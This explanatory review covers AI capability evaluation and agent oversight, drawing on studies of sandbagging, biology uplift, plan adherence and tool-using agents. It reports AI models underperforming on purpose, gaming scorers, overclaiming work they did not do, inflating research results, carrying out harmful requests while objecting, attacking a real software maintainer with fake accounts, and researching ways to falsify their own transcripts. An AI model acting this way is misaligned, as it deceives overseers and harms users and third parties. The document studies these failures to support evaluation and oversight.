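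Overconfidence may make one kind of sandbagging easier to catch. Suppose a model targets a score of 45 out of 100 and predicts that it will pass 90% of the tasks it tries to solve. It would try 50 and fail the rest on purpose. If its true success rate is 60%, it would score only 30. Barkan and colleagues argue that today's models would fall far enough below their target scores for evaluators to notice.

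Most underestimates probably have more ordinary causes. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited academic evaluations and checked whether they disclosed settings such as reasoning mode and tool use. It notes that a study could disclose everything and still understate a model's ability by using poor prompts.

### What each result allows an evaluator to conclude

| Result | What it supports | What may still be true |
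|---|---|---|
| The model describes the method correctly | It can produce the relevant information | It can't carry the method out |
| The model describes the method badly, or says it can't do the task | It doesn't give a good account when asked this way | It can do the task |
| The model attempts the task and fails | It fails with these prompts, tools and attempts | It would succeed with better ones |
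| The model attempts the task and succeeds | It can do the task in this setting | It is unreliable or would fail elsewhere |

Potemkin rates are evidence for the first row, and Claude's false account of how it adds is evidence for the second. One failed attempt with a basic prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evidence is much stronger, though not conclusive, if the model still fails after fine-tuning, with good tools and many attempts.

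### Knowledge questions about dangerous work

These distinctions matter most when developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers use many multiple-choice questions because they are cheap, safe and easy to grade. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its results on the 107 text-only questions of a virology test as a measure of knowledge rather than "end-to-end biological misuse capability". Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test tacit knowledge, the skills that people acquire by doing laboratory work, but such questions can test only whether a model recognises a description of a skill.

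Knowledge questions are better for ruling out danger than for showing that it exists. If a well-elicited model clearly lacks knowledge needed to help a beginner, it probably can't help much. A high score doesn't support the conclusion that a model can help, and leading models now score too high for these tests to rule much out. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions. But AISI says "knowledge alone is far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give, and it also tests models on writing protocols and troubleshooting.

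In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks that mimic the production of a virus. About half could use leading models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Although models at the time already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, only 5.2% of the people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

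These percentages represent four and five people, so the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm. People with models also tended to get further through the individual steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that beginners who had help from models failed only partly because they lacked the manual skill to follow good instructions. They examined a step in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, a problem that a model could solve from text alone. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong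 ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, which raises the success rate at the hands-on stage to 41%.

The models often gave wrong advice at this step despite their high benchmark scores, which partly caused the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models can help a beginner.

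In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with models outperformed beginners with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer, and sometimes outperformed experts. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. A protocol is a description of lab work, but AISI also reported that beginners had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

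Developers' reports now combine several kinds of evidence. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had outside biologists test it, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives their results. The biologists used knowledge questions, multi-step tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot, and expert assessment of a version without the usual safeguards. Removing safeguards is a form of elicitation, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have helped.

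Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, draws on automated tests and evaluations run by people. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people.

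## Agents: the plan stated, the actions taken and the report given

When an agent writes a plan, it predicts the steps it will take, not only its chance of success, and people often approve the work based on that plan. Suppose a company asks an agent to check the 60 files of a payment service before release. The agent plans to read every file, run the tests, and list any problems without changing the code. It later reports that it has reviewed everything. But it may have departed from the plan, done something it had objected to in writing, or reported work it never did.

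### Does an agent follow its own plan?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on simulated household tasks, two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and software repairs. Before each task, the model chose one of four kinds of plan. A *predefined* plan fixes all the steps in advance. With a *sequential* plan, the agent does one step at a time and revises the remaining steps as it goes. With a *hierarchical* plan, it splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. With *search*, it writes several plans, carries out each one, and keeps the best result.

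The researchers put the finished plan in the prompt of an ordinary agent, which picks one action, sees the result, and picks the next. Nothing forced the agent to follow the plan. A program then matched each planned step to the agent's actions, using rules written for each set of tasks. The program counted a plan as followed only if the agent did every step in the stated order, though other actions could come in between. By this standard, an agent that ran the payment service's tests before reading the files would not have followed its plan.

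| Plans kept | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Software repairs | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22–45% for three of these sets, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1%.

Agents followed long plans less often than short ones. On household tasks, DeepSeek followed 36.7% of plans with four or five steps and 21.4% of those with six or seven. These rates are roughly what we would expect if it missed each step about one time in five, since $0.8^{4.5}$ is 37% and $0.8^{6.5}$ is 23%. But Gemma's rate fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, while the same calculation gives 36% for the longer plans. Something besides the number of steps must make long plans harder to follow. Perhaps models write them for harder tasks.

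The exact rates depend on what counts as following a plan. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program's judgments matched theirs about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34, so neither the program nor a person is a very reliable judge.

### Whether keeping the plan helps

For each kind of plan, Oota and colleagues also wrote a separate control program that made the agent work as that kind of plan requires. The next table shows how often DeepSeek succeeded.

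| Setup | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Program that matches the kind of plan DeepSeek chose | 72.1% | 41.5% |
| Predefined plan on every task | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Best single kind of plan on every task | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) |

The paper's headline improvement on household tasks, from 48% (second row) to 92% (last row), is the gain from using search for everything. Matching the program to the agent's choice gave 72.1%. Search also gets several attempts at each task, but this explains only part of its advantage. When the researchers gave the agent without a plan three attempts and had the same judge pick the best, search still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on household tasks.

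The predefined program comes closest to testing the effect of simply making an agent follow its stated plan. On household tasks, it raised Gemma's success from 15.3% to 51.5% but hardly helped Qwen. On WebArena, it lowered DeepSeek's success from 47.2% to 37.2%. The comparison is loose because the prompt-only setup included different kinds of plans. Still, much of the improvement seems to come from dividing up the work or trying several approaches, rather than from following a fixed list of steps.

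An agent can also succeed without finishing its plan. With the hierarchical program, DeepSeek solved 84.0% of household tasks but completed every planned step in only 37.1%. In more than half of its successes, it must have left at least one planned step incomplete.

Plans that looked good were not much more likely to work. A language model rated the household plans from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 in the prompt-only setup, yet it failed more than half the tasks there. The task-level correlation between rating and success was at most 0.18 in every setup. Ratings bunched near the top of a scale can't predict much, so a stricter judge might do better. But someone who approves an agent's plan because it reads well is relying on much the same kind of judgment.

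### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent may also object to a request while carrying it out. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as hiding all female applicants from a hiring manager. The models had 21 general-purpose tools, none harmful in itself. The benchmark combined 108 scenarios with five languages, six levels or kinds of social pressure and two sets of instructions, for 194,400 trials across the 30 models.

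In 16,822 of these, the model called a tool that could do more than look something up and gave it substantive content. OpenAI's o4-mini then judged each case from the calls and the model's final message. It found that the model simply carried out the harmful request in 86.19% of cases and carried it out while refusing or objecting in 8.57%. In most of the rest, the model used the tool for something else, such as reporting the request to the compliance department.

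The 8.57% comes to about 1,440 cases, or less than 1% of all trials, because models usually made no such call. The rate was 50.37% for Llama-4-Scout and 37.55% for Llama-3.1-8B, but 3.90% for Qwen3-8B and 1.03% for GPT-4.1. The two Llama models account for about half of the cases, and without them the overall rate would be 4.7%. Six models never objected while acting, though some made very few calls. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so they could not have shown the mismatch.

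The judge's labels are approximate. One of the researchers labelled 83 Portuguese cases by hand and agreed with two-thirds of the judge's "objected but acted" labels. The judge identified 87.5% of the cases the researcher had given that label. Correcting for these errors gives an estimated rate of 12.89%, with a plausible range from 4.89% to 24.08%. This correction assumes that the judge errs equally often in other languages. On a shared sample of 607 responses, three judges from different companies gave similar rates, between 6.92% and 8.73%, but they could share the same mistakes.

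The label also doesn't record whether the agent objected before or after the call. An agent that refuses and then leaks a medical record has failed to do what it said it would, while one that leaks the record and then writes that it can't share such records has misreported what it did. Either would mislead someone who read only the final message.

When Bonás and colleagues replayed these calls in a simulated company, 69.26% of them changed the company's records or systems. A model may have learned to write refusals in conversation without learning to withhold the matching tool call, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.76% to 13.64% when the researchers removed the part of the prompt that told models to refuse unethical requests.

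### Reporting work that nobody did

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models tasks very like the payment example. The models had to review collections of files, one of which was a payment service awaiting release, and report how they had done it. Every collection fitted in the models' context windows and all the tools worked. The researchers say an agent *overclaims* if its final response reports work that its own record shows it didn't do. Applying this definition doesn't require judging the agent's intentions.

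A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. By this lenient test, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The agent claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only about a fifth.

The counts also set an upper limit on how often an agent's claim to have read everything can be true. The last column below gives this limit, assuming that every agent that opened all the files claimed a full review. If some didn't, the actual share of true claims is lower.

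| Model | Runs with every file opened | Incomplete runs with a misleading report | Claims of a full review that were true, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 96% | 33% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 76% | 69% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 80% | 47% |

Grok does best in the last column only because it usually left the gap unmentioned instead of claiming a full review.

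False claims of a full review also tended to hide missed defects. Agents that made them missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew to look further.

The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to everyday work. Skipping files can be sensible, since a good engineer may search for likely trouble spots instead of reading everything, but that doesn't justify claiming to have read the skipped files.

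Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent did the work. On a tedious task, claiming to have finished also takes much less work than finishing. They did not test this, though they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

Research write-ups are harder to check than lists of files. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable achieved no real gain.

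Fable and Sol both reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs. Because scores vary by chance, picking the best of several runs makes even a useless method look good. If the scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of ten runs will on average be about $1.5\sigma$ above the method's true mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for some of the measures. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

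Little in either write-up was directly false, but both barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on and described at length methods that did little. A reader could have checked every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or simply incoherent. The remark about fishing makes confusion a less likely explanation for Fable's repeats, but the evidence comes from only one task and two models.

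In Epoch's test, newer models had apparently memorised the human method from their training data, and in another experiment Fable 5 was given the paper itself, but none of them matched the original result.

### Calling an act wrong and doing it

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, describes several cases in which o3 gamed the scoring of a task. In one, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already calculated and interfered with the timing. When METR asked afterwards whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered no in 10 out of 10 attempts.

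The question may suggest that something is wrong, but o3 wasn't just giving the answer it invited, because on some other tasks it consistently answered that its hacks did fit the user's intentions. METR concludes that the model generally understood what users wanted and that the problem was misaligned goals, not incapacity. That conclusion fits the first case well, but in the others o3 may have misjudged what the user wanted or regarded finding loopholes as part of the challenge.

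Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR figures showing that o3 planned a hack in 16 of 20 attempts with the original prompt and 19 of 20 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. The difference is too small to show that the instruction increased hacking. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 of 20 attempts.

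This behaviour was less common elsewhere. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and over 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring program. o3 also described its hacks openly in its reasoning and code, so they were easier to catch than the inflated research results.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* lists unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of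 the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Mythos 5, out of 43. If both reports cover the same runs, the other models account for one such run out of 79.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. While acting, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They found similar results in models from other companies.

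Mythos 5 may have formed different beliefs in the two settings, much as smaller models knew the lengths of two rivers and still picked the wrong one. Or it may already have been set on the attack and produced a reason to permit it. The published summary doesn't show which happened. Either way, asking a model whether an act would be harmful is a poor way to predict whether the model will do it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

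### A failure, a change of plan or a cover-up

Suppose the agent checking the payment service reads 45 of the 60 files and reports a full review. It may have lost track of its place, as models do in long sums. It may have noticed that the other 15 files were automatically generated copies and sensibly skipped them. Or it may have known that the review was incomplete and concealed that. The plan and the report look the same in all three cases, so other evidence is needed to tell which one occurred.

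| Evidence | Failed execution | Reasonable change of plan | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came just before the departure | A mistake, a repeated action or an unfinished step | New information that made the step unnecessary or unwise | Anything, including an ordinary failure |
| The resulting state | Often incomplete or wrong | Still meets the user's goal and limits | May be good or bad |
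| The report | May be wrong because the agent lost track | Can explain the change | Leaves out or falsifies something the agent had recognised |
| A useful experiment | Shorten the task or supply a checklist | Take away the new information | Change whether the agent expects anyone to check |

The experiments in the last row are the best way to separate the causes, because each changes only one of them. If the agent reads all the files when it has a checklist, it had probably lost track of its progress. If it reads the 15 files once they are no longer copies, it had probably skipped them because it saw they were copies. If it admits the gap only when it expects someone to compare the report with the file log, concealment becomes a much more likely explanation, although a warning about checks might also make it more careful.

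A false report does not by itself prove concealment. An agent can forget which files it opened, or repeat a false claim from another agent to which it delegated work. Smyth and colleagues' main experiments show that reports were false or incomplete, but not why. The case for concealment is stronger for the repeated training runs, because the models had written down what was wrong with those runs and then mostly or entirely left them out of their reports. But a transcript without such an admission doesn't rule out concealment, since models' written reasoning often omits things that influenced them.

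These causes can occur together. An agent might mistakenly skip a file, notice, and then hide the mistake. The causes also don't cover every case. o3's hacks were neither slips nor reasonable changes, and it carried them out openly, though it later called them contrary to the user's intention.

The plan study doesn't separate the causes either, because its program would give the same mark to an agent that forgot a step and one that found the step unnecessary. The bandit and *STOCKTAKE* experiments are similarly ambiguous, because an agent with the right analysis may still have been unable to turn it into a good decision.

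### Using a plan without trusting it

An agent's plan is most useful when someone treats it as a prediction and checks it. If the agent opened every file in 20 of the company's 50 earlier recorded reviews, the company should expect about a 40% chance that it will do so this time, however confident the new plan sounds. Agents' own forecasts of their success are a poor substitute for this record because they are usually too high.

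Each promise in the plan needs its own check. A log of what the tools returned shows which files the agent opened, but not whether it understood them. The company can check the test results by running the tests again on a clean copy. It can check that the agent left the code alone by comparing the code before and after, or better, it can deny the agent permission to change the code.

Action logs need to be paired with checks of the resulting state. In *Lumen-bench*, about three in ten of the calls that models made while objecting changed nothing, and some calls in other cases were attempts to report wrongdoing. Counting tool calls would miss these differences. Checking only the state is not enough either, because a good test score can come from a good program or a hacked scorer.

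The agent must not be able to edit the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in another incident had researched ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts.

An agent can record each departure from its plan when it happens, with the reason, so that a reviewer can compare these notes with the log. This is better than stopping the agent at every departure, which would waste much of its work, since departures are common and often harmless. Departures that the agent recorded and explained can wait for the final review, but any it left out deserve a closer look, even if the result is fine. For steps that would be hard to undo, such as deleting data or releasing the software, a program outside the agent can block the action until a person approves that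 particular step.
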